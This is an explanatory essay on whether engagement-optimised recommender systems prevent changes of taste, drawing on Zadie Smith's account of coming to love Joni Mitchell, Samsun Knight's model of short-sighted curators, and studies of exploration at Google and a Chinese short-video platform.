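# Recommendation algorithms, surprise and changes of taste

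## Taste, recommendation and what "perfectly optimised" could mean

A recommender system is software that picks and orders a few items from a large catalogue for each user, such as the next song on a streaming service, the videos on a home page or the posts in a social feed. Most of these systems use people's past behaviour to predict what each user will respond to next. But taste, a person's lasting dispositions to enjoy some kinds of work and not others, can change. People often come to love music, films and books that they disliked at first or would never have looked for. This raises the question of whether media chosen or made to fit people's existing tastes can crowd out the experiences that change those tastes.

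The novelist Zadie Smith (2012) describes one such change in herself in *Some Notes on Attunement*. She first heard the singer Joni Mitchell at a college gathering when she was twenty, and could hardly recognise the out-of-tune wailing as singing. Some thirteen years later, her husband played Mitchell in the car on the way to a wedding in Wales, and Smith begged him to switch it off. They stopped to see the ruins of Tintern Abbey, where she began to hum Mitchell in the sun, hardly aware that she was doing it. The songs now bring on tears she can't control, and she won't play them in company.

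Suppose a recommender had chosen everything she heard from the age of twenty. Its data would have been a long record of soul and hip-hop, one contemptuous hearing of Mitchell, and later perhaps a frantic attempt to skip. Any competent system would have predicted from this that she would dislike the next Mitchell song. That prediction would have been right for years, and then one afternoon it would have been wrong. In fact, she heard the music because friends kept taking her CDs out of the player and a driver would not give in.

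This is one anecdote, and nobody can test what would have happened if Smith had heard different music. She isn't sure herself what changed her taste. She had learned nothing new about Mitchell and had never made herself listen. She guesses that the music reached her while her critical mind was busy with the abbey, in which case the song was only part of the cause.

### How a recommender chooses

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together how the large platforms' recommenders work from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same four stages on each platform. The first is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, typically the same items for every user.

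Candidate generation then cuts what is left to about 500 items that the user might want. The pool can contain billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). No platform can examine that many closely at every visit, so this stage is crude. Some services mostly gather recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others run a small model that approximates the larger one used in the next stage. A song dropped at this stage never gets a full score, even if it might have scored well.

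Ranking gives each surviving item a number. Machine-learning models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely this user is to like the item, comment on it, share it and so on; the system multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. The general name for such measured use, which also takes in clicks, plays, watch time and returns to the service, is engagement. The philosopher Etienne Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, a paper on authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

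Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like the item if it appears, and dwell time is how long the user looks at it. The example below compares two video clips for a listener with the tastes Smith had at twenty. One clip shows a soul singer she plays every week, and the other shows Joni Mitchell. The estimates are invented. Dwell time is in minutes, and the fake-account and news terms are zero for both clips.

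| Term | Weight | Soul clip, estimate | Soul clip, points | Mitchell clip, estimate | Mitchell clip, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 1.5 | 6.00 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6.65 | | 1.41 |

The soul clip wins easily, mostly on dwell time. But suppose the Mitchell clip also had a 2 per cent chance of starting a lifelong attachment. The formula has no term for that. The Mitchell clip trails by 5.24 points, so a new term would need a weight of 262 (5.24 divided by 0.02) to bring it level, compared with 10 for a share. Given what Mitchell's songs came to mean to her, 262 may not be absurd. But somebody would have to choose that weight and estimate the 2 per cent, which is hard to estimate from the records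 of a system that seldom shows people what they seem to dislike.

Formulas in use have the same form. X, formerly Twitter, describes the final score in its main feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and in August 2026 it published the weights. Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link to share it, −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of the action, not by a count of past actions, and the negative weights are large partly because people so rarely take those actions. A post with a 5 per cent chance of drawing a "not interested" still loses 2.16 points, over four times what a certain like would add, so work that irritates people at first does badly under such a rule. The weights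 change quickly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives the December 2026 figures as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested".

Re-ranking, the last stage, adjusts the order so that the items at the top of the list are not all alike. Instagram has penalised successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping how many similar videos can appear close together. Platforms do this partly for commercial reasons. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that less variety may engage people more in the short term but spoil the service for them over time. However, re-ranking works only on candidates that got through the earlier stages, and a varied list may still contain nothing that the user would find strange.

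### Novelty, surprise and acquired taste

Something is novel if it is new to the person, like the Talking Heads album Smith came upon in a Vancouver record shop and had never heard of. Surprise is the gap between what a person expected and what came, and it can happen with something familiar. During the argument in the car, Smith complained that one bit of the Mitchell song was just "Jingle Bells", and her husband, who already loved the song, listened and realised for the first time that she was right. Something new can also be unsurprising, such as a favourite band's tenth album. Serendipity is an unexpected encounter that the person turns out to value, as the drive to Wales proved to be in retrospect.

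These states last for very different lengths of time. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) follows the psychologist Klaus Scherer in treating a liking as an attitude, which is stable and fairly mild, and surprise as an emotion, which is intense and brief. It classes serendipity as a mixture that includes surprise. Engineers who try to produce serendipity generally look for items that are both unexpected and relevant to the user. Joni Mitchell fails the second condition, because she was not relevant by any measure taken before the abbey.

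A discovered taste appears on first contact, because the person was already disposed to it. Smith feels sure she would have been excited immediately if she had visited James Joyce in 1907 and picked up his notes for *Ulysses*. An acquired taste forms only through repeated exposure, learning or effort. Smith acquired her taste for Dostoyevsky by forcing herself to reread *Crime and Punishment*, having been certain well into her late twenties that she disliked him. Her taste for Mitchell is harder to classify, because it took no effort but did not come on first contact. Looking back, she suspects that the affinity had always been there.

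A recommendation system has to find the right item only once to uncover a discovered taste, but to help someone acquire a taste, it may have to show them an item that has already failed. Its models treat each failure as evidence against showing the item again.

Engineers call it exploitation when a system shows an item it predicts the viewer will like, such as the soul clip. They call it exploration when the system shows an item whose reception is uncertain, to learn about it or to let a liking form. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code that X released, found a small amount of exploration. The code can raise one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. This helps an obscure post get seen and helps the platform learn about it, but does nothing in particular for a viewer who might, on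 the fifth try, come to enjoy a kind of thing she can't stand now.

*Taste and the algorithm* (Arielli, 2018) describes Spotify's Discover Weekly playlist, which drew on other listeners' behaviour, writing about music and analysis of the audio. Spotify's taste profiles also rated how much novelty each listener preferred. Someone who had always stuck to familiar music would presumably have got a low rating, and so fewer chances to find out that she liked novelty more than her habits suggested.

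### Three things to be perfect at

"Perfectly optimised" means little until somebody says what the system is optimising, and there are at least three candidates.

A system could predict perfectly what a user will click, play or finish this evening, and always show whatever has the highest predicted engagement. The listener in the table would then get soul singers and no Joni Mitchell, tonight and every later night, as long as the system's predictions stay the same.

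A perfectly optimised recommender could also be one that satisfies the preferences a person has and endorses now. Arielli distinguishes "finding optimization", which serves what users want, from "engagement optimization", which keeps them looking. The two often coincide, but behaviour alone can't show when they don't. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may merely have caught his eye, and he may have no considered preference between the two kinds. He may think it a waste of time and would rather have had the first, or he would rather have had something else altogether. He may have watched it out of hatred, or not seen it at all because his spouse was talking to him. The log records the same twelve seconds in all six cases, so a system that aimed at endorsed preferences would have to ask people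 what they want.

Asking people what they want would not settle everything, because they can endorse a dislike and also wish that they liked more things. If a system had asked Smith in the car, she would have told it not to play Mitchell, and meant it. Yet in the same essay she describes feeling melancholy in the record shop, wondering whether it was too late to get into Talking Heads and what kind of person she would be if she knew their music well. A system can't fully satisfy that kind of wish without sometimes recommending things people say they dislike.

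The most ambitious optimiser would maximise satisfaction over a whole life in which tastes may change. It differs from the others in its planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts the results of what it shows now. Over an evening, a Mitchell song is an annoyance, but over forty years a few annoying minutes in a car matter very little compared with what followed. The total also has to include the failures, and if the chance of success is 2 per cent, forty-nine in fifty such attempts would lead nowhere. It also has to add up the satisfactions of a woman who feels that she and the girl who hated Joni are "two people who happen to have shared the same body", and it isn't obvious whose verdict should count.

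Whether perfect optimisation would stop tastes from changing may therefore depend on the target. A system that optimises for engagement now could easily stop a change like this one. If the target is endorsed preferences, much depends on what people want their own tastes to become. A system that maximised lifetime satisfaction could not, by definition, withhold a change that would raise the total. The questions then are whether anyone could build such a system, and whether satisfaction is the right thing to add up.

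### What the worry needs

For optimised media to cost people tastes that they would have come to love, four claims have to hold together:

1. Changes of taste depend on certain encounters, often with work that the person does not expect to like.
2. Optimisation removes those encounters from the feed.
3. Nothing else supplies them.
4. The loss matters.

The worry, at least in this form, fails if any one of its claims is false. The story of the drive to Wales fits the claim that taste depends on encounters, though the abbey may also have contributed to the change. It also gives a reason to think that losing such encounters would matter, judged by Smith's own later views. The arithmetic of the two clips makes it plausible that a system scoring by immediate engagement would remove such encounters from the feed. But the story counts against the claim that nothing else supplies them, because Smith's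 came from her husband, who controlled the car stereo. Friends and record shops can still provide them too, unless a well-chosen queue takes up the hours when those encounters would have happened, a kind of loss called displacement.

There are roughly four views on this. The first is that accurate recommendation keeps new tastes from forming because it keeps giving people what they already like. The second is that only a poor optimiser would do this, and that a better one would also provide surprises. The third is that optimised media do change tastes, and that the danger is in what people come to like as a result. The fourth is that finding art for oneself has a value that preference scores don't measure, so something would be missing even if a perfect system had picked the same song for the same stretch of road.

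## The case that accurate recommendation keeps new tastes from forming

How much someone enjoys a piece of music depends partly on how much similar music they have heard before. A recommender that learns from responses records the enjoyment but not that earlier listening, and most of the case against accurate recommendation is based on this omission.

Economists have had models of this dependence since the 1970s. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treated a person's past consumption of a good as a stock that affects how much of it they want now. ArtsJournal's *gary becker the economic way of thinking and the arts* (2014) calls it perhaps Gary Becker's most cited paper among economists who study the arts. In its simplest form the stock follows this rule:

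S(next) = (1 − δ) × S(now) + c

S is the stock, c is what the person consumes in the current period, and δ is the share of the stock that wears off before the next period. A larger stock makes people want more cigarettes and leaves them worse off. Becker and Murphy used the term "beneficial addiction" for cases where a larger stock makes people want more and leaves them better off, as it can with music. Economists use the term "consumption capital" for a stock of past exposure that makes later exposure to the same kind of thing more enjoyable.

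Two features of Becker and Murphy's model matter for recommendation. First, it has tipping points, where consuming slightly more can lead to a large and lasting habit and consuming slightly less can lead to giving up altogether. One more concert, or one fewer, could decide whether somebody ends up loving opera. Second, its consumers plan ahead. Someone who knew that opera would be worth ten dull evenings would buy the ten tickets without needing a curator.

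In the older model, more familiarity is always better, and the listener chooses what to hear. Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, changes both assumptions in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. He explains the paper for general readers in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. In his model, enjoyment rises with familiarity, peaks and then falls into staleness, the loss of enjoyment that comes from too much exposure. Psychologists have long described such an inverted U, and *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a review that looked for it in more than a century of research on music. Knight also replaces the listener's choice with that of a curator whose goal is engagement.

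For that curator, engagement becomes hard to interpret, because it can reflect either how good a song is or how well the listener already knows how to listen to songs of that kind. A low figure may mean only that she has not heard enough of the style yet.

### Two styles and a planning horizon

The numbers below are invented. A listener can hear one of two styles at a time. Style A gives her 6 points of enjoyment at every hearing. Style B gives her 2 points at first and rises by one point each time, up to 9. The last two columns show what happens if she tires of A, so that her enjoyment of it stays at 6 for five hearings and then falls by one point each time until it reaches 1.

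| Hearing | A, total | B, this time | B, total | Stale A, this time | Stale A, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 | 48 | 9 | 44 | 3 | 42 |
| 9 | 54 | 9 | 53 | 2 | 44 |
| 10 | 60 | 9 | 62 | 1 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 9 | 152 | 1 | 55 |

After five hearings, A leads B by 30 points to 20. A trial that ended there would drop B, although B now scores as much per hearing as A and would have scored 7 on the sixth. B's total passes A's at the tenth hearing, and after 20 hearings B leads 152 to 120. If A goes stale, B is ahead by the eighth hearing and leads by nearly a hundred points after 20.

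If A stays steady, a curator will choose B only if it adds up at least the next ten hearings. With a shorter horizon it will keep choosing A, because B never gets the early hearings that would improve it. Discounting, which means giving less weight to later enjoyment, has the same effect as a short horizon. In this example, a curator that gives each hearing less than about 86 per cent of the weight of the one before will never start on B, however many future hearings it counts.

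Knight's model has the same two parts: a listener whose appreciation rises and falls with exposure, and a curator that picks what she hears. Dolan (2026) describes it in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*. Knight proved his results mathematically, then checked them by averaging the outcomes of a thousand simulated trials. He tracked the listener's discounted enjoyment over a long period and the curator's exploration rate. He compared a curator that has the wrong model of taste with one that has the right model but plans badly.

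### A curator that understands taste but is short-sighted

The second of those is more surprising because it already accounts fully for the effect of familiarity. It correctly predicts that B would reach 9, but also that the gain would come after the evaluation period, so it explores too little. Platforms usually run experiments for weeks or months, while Knight thinks tastes for whole genres develop over years or decades. A three-month test of unfamiliar music would therefore measure listeners' early annoyance but end before they came to enjoy it.

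Companies have begun to look beyond the next click. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, mentions that Spotify's researchers have tested systems that use early signals to estimate whether a listener will stay with a newly discovered podcast for two months. Two months is far longer than an evening but still short on Knight's timescale. It may suit podcasts better than genres, since a listener who already knows a podcast's language and format has less to learn before she can enjoy it.

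Staleness can help the listener by leading even a short-sighted curator to try something new. Suppose that A goes stale as in the table, that one turn's rest restores it to 6, and that the curator looks only one hearing ahead. It plays A nine times, until the next hearing would give 1, and then plays B, which gives 2. The curator then returns to A, which has recovered, but B's next hearing is now worth 3, so B gets another turn a little sooner. If the listener keeps what she gains each time, B overtakes a fresh A after about forty hearings, and the curator has taught her to like it.

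Two things could prevent that. The first is Becker and Murphy's δ. If her appreciation of B wears off during the long runs of A, B gives 2 points every time it is played and never improves. The second is another style she likes as much as A. The curator could then play each favourite for five hearings and switch before it went stale, without ever playing B. Knight makes a related point about large catalogues, in which a platform can rotate a narrow set of familiar material while good unfamiliar work stays undiscovered. The listener in the invented case isn't bored, since she gets 6 points at every hearing for the rest of her life and doesn't know she could have had 9.

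So the argument describes two harms, and either can occur without the other. Listeners may tire of what they like, and they may never come to like something else. A platform has good commercial reasons to notice the first harm, because bored subscribers leave, but it lacks that incentive to notice the second, because people don't cancel a subscription over a taste they never acquired.

### A curator that mistakes familiarity for quality

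Knight's other curator assumes that each style has a fixed quality and that engagement measures it. After five hearings of each style in the table, it would rate A at 6 and B at 4, the average of B's scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both averages are correct, but using them as forecasts is a mistake, because the next hearing of B would give 7.

This is a realistic mistake, or at least it used to be. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering* (2016) criticized recommenders for normally treating preferences as fixed, although consumption changes them. More recent systems do adapt to changes. At Netflix, for example, recent viewing gradually outweighs the preferences a member gave on joining. But a recommender can track a listener's growing boredom week by week without representing its own part in causing it.

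Once the curator acts on its estimates, it shapes the data it learns from next. It plays more of whatever scored well, the listener gets used to that and then tired of it on a predictable schedule, and the curator learns the schedule. Knight calls the end point a self-confirming equilibrium, a game theory term for a situation in which someone's beliefs fit everything they observe, and any errors would show only if they acted differently. The curator's forecasts can then be almost perfect while the listener does badly. They accurately predict what happens if the curator keeps doing what it has been doing, but it has no data on what would happen otherwise. In Knight's model, the curator's exploration rate falls to zero.

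In a related result, called straddling, the curator alternates between two poor options. It plays a good style so often that the listener is sick of it, and a weak one just often enough to confirm that it is weak. In another invented case, a good style gives 10 points when it is rare and steadily less as it takes up more of the queue, down to 2 when it fills the queue completely. A mediocre style gives 3 however often it is played. A curator that assumes that quality is fixed will keep giving more slots to the good style until it fills seven slots in eight, when it also gives only 3.

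At that point the two records agree, every forecast is correct, and the listener averages 3 points. If the curator cut the good style to half the slots, that style would give 6 points and the average would rise to 4.5. But the curator has no reason in the data to make the cut, and would expect swapping one 3-point style for another to make no difference.

In *Recommendations with Feedback*, the economists Iyer and Manso (2021) modelled a recommender that aims to be accurate and whose recommendations affect the quality of the product. They found that its recommendations become self-fulfilling. In Knight's model the recommendations change the listener instead of the product, but in both cases a good record of prediction is weak evidence that the recommender chose well.

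Knight had a similar experience as a Spotify customer. He told Dolan that he loved many of the songs it first found for him, but that it kept recommending them until he couldn't stand them. He also applies the idea to superhero films, where Marvel's success produced the data that justified making more of the same. In 2025, for the first time since 2011, no superhero film took more than $700 million worldwide. Audiences may have grown tired of the formula, but weaker films or a smaller cinema audience could also explain this, and box-office totals aren't enough to identify the cause.

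### Why a less accurate system can do better

Mistakes might free a precise curator that has got stuck, and Knight's title comes from this result. As he adds random error to the curator's predictions, the listener's welfare first rises and then falls. Moderate errors give an overplayed favourite time to recover and give an unfamiliar style some of the hearings it needs. With large errors, the curator can no longer predict what anybody likes. According to Dolan, the benefit was even clearer when Knight's model had three or more items, because an accurate curator might never give enough exposure to a new item that might be very enjoyable.

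Styles A and B show the same pattern over 200 hearings, if A stays at 6 points and the listener keeps whatever liking for B she has gained. A curator that looks one hearing ahead and never errs always plays A, so she averages 6 points. If it picks the wrong style one time in ten, she has heard B five times by accident after about fifty hearings. A sixth hearing would give her 7 points, so the curator starts choosing B, and she averages about 8 over all 200 hearings. If it errs half the time, it is choosing at random. She comes to like B sooner, but the curator still plays A about half the time, and her average falls to about 7.4.

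Too little error doesn't help her either. With one mistake in a hundred, she will typically hear B only twice in the 200 hearings. She loses seven points from those two hearings, usually without developing a taste for B.

A curator that looked far enough ahead and played B from the start would give her an average of nearly 8.9, better than any of these. The errors help only because the curator lacks that foresight, and Salvador is right that a platform could introduce variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. Knight similarly wants platforms to judge recommendations over longer periods, to treat a listener's familiarity as a product of the platform's own past menus, and to commit to more exploration than looks worthwhile in any single test. He objects to accuracy about the wrong thing, or over too short a time. A recommender that could predict all of B's curve would be more accurate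 than the one he criticises, and there would be no reason for it to keep the listener on A.

Some companies already explore on purpose. Salvador reports that in tests on millions of users, a Spotify podcast system raised discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 per cent and non-habitual listening on the home screen by up to 5.4 per cent. These figures don't show whether anyone acquired a taste, because a new show can easily be one the listener was already disposed to like.

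### Hip-hop without the block parties

Knight's main example is hip-hop. On 11 August 1973, eighteen-year-old Clive Campbell, later known as DJ Kool Herc, played at his sister's back-to-school party in the Bronx and looped the percussion breaks from funk records on two turntables. "Rapper's Delight" showed in 1979 that this music could sell, yet black radio stations were reluctant to play it for years, and hip-hop took two decades to become the best-selling genre in America. Knight asks what would have happened if a recommendation algorithm had controlled all music discovery in 1978. In this scenario, the algorithm recommends some early hip-hop to people who are used to disco and funk. They respond weakly because they would need to hear it several times to appreciate it, and the algorithm permanently stops recommending the genre.

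The story makes the mechanism easy to grasp, but it isn't evidence for it, since nobody ran that test in 1978. The actual history is partly evidence against it. Human gatekeepers, including hostile radio programmers, turned hip-hop away, and it grew anyway. It might also have grown under an algorithm that wasn't designed to exclude it, unless that algorithm controlled everything people heard.

The algorithm in the thought experiment also judges hip-hop by how a sample of disco and funk listeners respond. A personalised recommender could instead predict each listener's response separately. Some people at those parties presumably liked the music at once, and the recommender could have kept playing it to them without playing it to the disco fans. A radio station has to play the same record to everybody, so personalisation might have given hip-hop an audience sooner. But the argument is about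 the disco fan who needed ten hearings to like the music, and personalisation would have done less for her.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Knight recruited no listeners. He proves what follows if tastes and curators behave as he assumes, but he doesn't measure how much anyone has lost. Salvador notes that the paper doesn't calculate how many subscribers leave out of boredom or establish that Netflix or Spotify is making its service stale. Knight does write that Spotify has become noticeably more conservative in recent years, but his summary gives no measurements for this. Dolan adds that the model simplifies human psychology to isolate particular mechanisms, and that results might vary with people's habits and each platform's design.

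The model, in which liking rises by one point per hearing, leaves out sudden changes of taste. It fits Zadie Smith's acquired taste for Dostoyevsky well, but she came to like Joni Mitchell in one afternoon. A system could play such a listener the right song for years without detecting any improvement that would justify playing it again. If many changes of taste are that sudden, even a patient curator might not know when to persist.

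The value of exploring also depends on how many unfamiliar styles are like B. The curator does not know in advance which ones will improve, and some will always give 2 points. If the listener tries one of those for five hearings, she loses 20 points compared with staying on A. Over 20 hearings, finding B gains her only 32 points, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least two in five unfamiliar styles turn out like B. Over 200 hearings the gain is 572, and one in twenty-nine is enough. A long horizon thus makes exploration worthwhile even when most of it fails. But people would have to sit through a lot of music that they will never like, and no one has measured what proportion of unfamiliar styles are really like B.

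The argument depends most on the assumption that the curator controls nearly everything the listener hears. Suppose a curator compares the total value of her next five hearings of A with that of her next five hearings of B. On its own, it will never play B. But if a friend plays her B three times, her next five hearings of B are worth 35 points against 30 for A, and the curator should switch once it finds out. If she then searches for B herself, the search goes into her record, and the system can help her explore a style it would never have introduced. The argument therefore requires that friends, radio and record shops supply almost no hearings of B, because a few are enough to undo the trap.

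People who choose without a recommender may not range very widely either. In the simulations of *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), users without a recommender stayed closer to what they had just consumed than users with one, as long as similar items tended to have similar value. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which an improved recommender moved plays from a few superstar titles towards a larger middle group and raised engagement. This is evidence against the idea that accuracy simply gives everyone more of the biggest hits, but it is compatible with Knight's argument, because people may spread out over more titles when a system matches them better to the tastes they already have.

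Knight's theory predicts that systems built for short-term engagement will produce narrower recommendations and faster boredom than human curation. To test this, he proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones and tracking how people respond to different amounts of exposure. Dolan suggests also looking at streaming records from before and after highly targeted recommendation arrived. Both would be good tests of staleness, since boredom leaves traces in the data, but a taste that never formed leaves no such trace. A listener who would have loved B after ten hearings has the same record as one who would always have hated it, and to tell them apart, researchers would have to play B to both ten times.

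## The case that a better optimiser would supply the surprise

The curator in Knight's model keeps its listener on style A because it looks only a few hearings ahead, or because it treats her weak early response to B as final. An engineer could try to correct either mistake. On the second of the four views, narrow recommendations are a sign of poor optimisation. If people gain from acquiring new tastes, an optimiser that counts those gains will recommend things that lead to them, including some that people dislike at the time.

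Stated this generally, the argument is close to true by definition. The practical difficulties are how a system could identify which unwelcome encounters are worth it, and whether the company running it would want to find out.

### Counting later enjoyment

Engineers who want a system to take account of later results usually have it maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe a recommender of this kind at Google. Slightly simplified, it values showing an item now at:

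R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the user's response to the item, r₁ the response to whatever comes next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only r₀ counts. If it is close to 1, responses far in the future count almost as much as r₀.

In the two-style example, A gives 6 points at every hearing, while B gives 2 at first and gains a point each time until it reaches 9. B therefore starts four points behind and has seven permanent points to come, the first of them one hearing away and the last seven hearings away. Playing B from now on beats playing A when those seven points, each discounted for the wait, add up to more than four:

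γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ > 4

The sum passes 4 when γ is about 0.86. The table gives the discounted totals for a listener who hears one style for ever.

| γ per hearing | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| 0.86 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 0.90 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| 0.95 | 120.0 | 154.6 |

With a discount factor above 0.86, the optimiser picks B without any special rule in favour of variety. A factor of 0.86 still discounts the future heavily. If the listener hears one song a month, enjoyment a year away gets only about 16 per cent of the weight of enjoyment today. But the calculation uses B's whole curve, which a system doesn't have when B is new to it.

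### A bonus for the untried

The usual remedy for this kind of ignorance is to add a bonus to the score of anything the system has tried too little to judge. A well-known version, the upper-confidence-bound rule, always plays the option with the highest score on this formula:

Score = average reward so far + c × √(ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of plays, n is the number of plays of this option, and c sets how much the system explores. The bonus shrinks as the option gets more plays and grows slowly while the system plays other options.

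Suppose the system has played A eighteen times and B twice, and B's average is 2.5. With c at 3, A scores 7.2 and B 6.2, and the system doesn't play B again for about forty hearings. With c at 5, B scores 8.6 against A's 8.0, so the system plays B next. It then plays B eight times in the next eleven hearings, after which B's average is higher than A's. Even with c at 3, B always gets another turn eventually because ln t keeps growing, whereas a curator without a bonus would have dropped B permanently.

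The rule wasn't designed for a listener who learns, though. Its standard form assumes that each option has a fixed average payoff, and it plays B to measure that payoff more precisely. Playing B also happens to raise the payoff, but the rule's estimate lags behind. B gives 9 points at its eighth hearing, when its average so far is only 5.5. Nothing in the rule favours B over other unfamiliar styles, either. With a hundred of them in the catalogue, the listener would need two hundred hearings just to try each one twice.

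### What exploration did at Google

It is hard to measure whether exploration helps on a real platform. Companies normally run an A/B test, which compares a random group of users who get a new system with another group who keep the old one. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) at Google noted that such tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement or even a negative one.

However, the two groups share a catalogue and the data that train the system. Suppose the exploring group sits through a hundred obscure videos and two of them turn out to be excellent. The system learns this from the group's responses and starts recommending the two videos to everybody. Both groups benefit, but only the exploring group had to sit through the rest, so comparing the groups shows the drawback of exploration but not its benefit.

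The team therefore divided the catalogue as well as the users. Each group could see only its own share of the items, and anything found through exploration stayed within the group that found it. In another design, each group's system learned only from that group's data. Exploration increased the number of items that found an audience. To test whether a larger usable catalogue benefited users, the team removed part of the catalogue for some of them, and the number of satisfied daily users fell.

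This is good evidence that a platform can gain by looking past the immediate response. It is weaker evidence about changes of taste, because the exploration was meant to find an audience for each item, and the easiest audience to find for an obscure video is the people who like it straight away.

Chen and colleagues aimed for something closer to a change of taste, which they call user exploration. This means finding out what else a particular person might enjoy. They grouped items that people tended to consume one after another into 10,000 topic clusters. When a user responded well to a recommendation from a cluster they hadn't touched in the past week, the system multiplied the reward by four. For comparison, they built another version that simply spread its recommendations more widely.

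In tests on past data, both versions made the recommendations about equally diverse, and both became less accurate. The share of recommendations that were both welcome and outside the user's known topics rose from 3.7 to 4.4 per cent with the fourfold reward, and fell to 3.3 per cent with a strong dose of plain variety. In live tests on a platform serving billions of users, the fourfold reward significantly improved the company's main measure of enjoyment, while plain variety did not. Users in the fourfold-reward group also engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap grew steadily over six weeks. When the team also had the system flag past surprises in each user's history, more of the occasional visitors became regular ones.

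So the recommender was less accurate by the standard measure but served people better by the company's own, because its designers had built it to favour a particular kind of inaccuracy, which Knight's random errors can't do.

But the bonus multiplies the reward, so an item that earns no reward gains nothing from it. Chen and colleagues chose multiplication so that the system wouldn't favour strangeness for its own sake. Their full formula also counts later rewards only when the item itself got a positive response. Style B would still be recommended, because four times its first 2 points is 8, more than A's 6, although the bonus then lapses until B has been absent from the listener's history for a week. A song that the listener hated would score zero, even if she came to love it thirteen years later. The method is good at finding discovered tastes and encouraging mild interest, but it doesn't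 work for encounters like Zadie Smith's with Joni Mitchell.

### The sleep reminder

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small constant to the clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, and removed it for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

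Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received a clip during the campaign week, compared with 2 per cent of the second. The first group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher than the second's, and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, its late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

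Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been stuck in what they call an inaction zone. It rarely showed some users videos related to celebrities, so it collected few responses to them, and those few were too weak to change what it recommended. The reminders produced stronger responses, and the system revised its estimates of what these users liked. The inaction zone closely resembles the self-confirming equilibrium in Knight's model, and one extra video in a feed of about 400 a day seems to have been enough to move the system out of it.

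The evidence for this reading is fairly good. The feeds stayed different after the boost ended, and the categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already watched. The share of celebrity videos rose most for people who had been getting a moderate number of them, presumably because the boost gave the system the most new information about these people. Luo and colleagues can't rule out the possibility that the clips made people fonder of the app. But a general fondness should also have increased viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed didn't include, and that hardly changed.

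The resulting shift in recommendations is less encouraging. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9 per cent and to anime by 2.5 per cent, while books lost 2.4 per cent, music 1.0 and art 0.9. These changes are small: games went from 3.9 per cent of the feed to about 4.1. Still, the platform ranked videos by predictions of watching, liking and sharing, and exploration improved that ranking. The campaign's public aim was to get users to sleep, but Luo and colleagues leave open whether they were better off.

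So exploration can free a recommender from a poor equilibrium, but the recommender's own measure determines what counts as poor. An optimiser with a different measure might have used the same information to recommend more books, or to stop at one o'clock.

### Whether the taste was there all along

The claim that an optimiser should count the gains from new tastes assumes that one scale can measure enjoyment before and after the change. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), a well-known defence of that assumption in economics, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. It reads the proverb in its title to mean that people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which are there every year and are the same for everyone.

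Stigler and Becker took up the old observation that the more good music people hear, the more they want. In their account, people use their time and skill to produce "music appreciation" rather than consuming music directly. The skill, a form of consumption capital, grows with past listening. If an hour of opera yields 2 units of appreciation to a beginner and 9 to a practised listener, each unit takes the beginner thirty minutes and the practised listener less than seven. The practised listener goes to more operas because appreciation takes less time to produce, while the desire for it is unchanged. They treated advertising similarly, as something that changes what buyers believe about a product without changing what they want.

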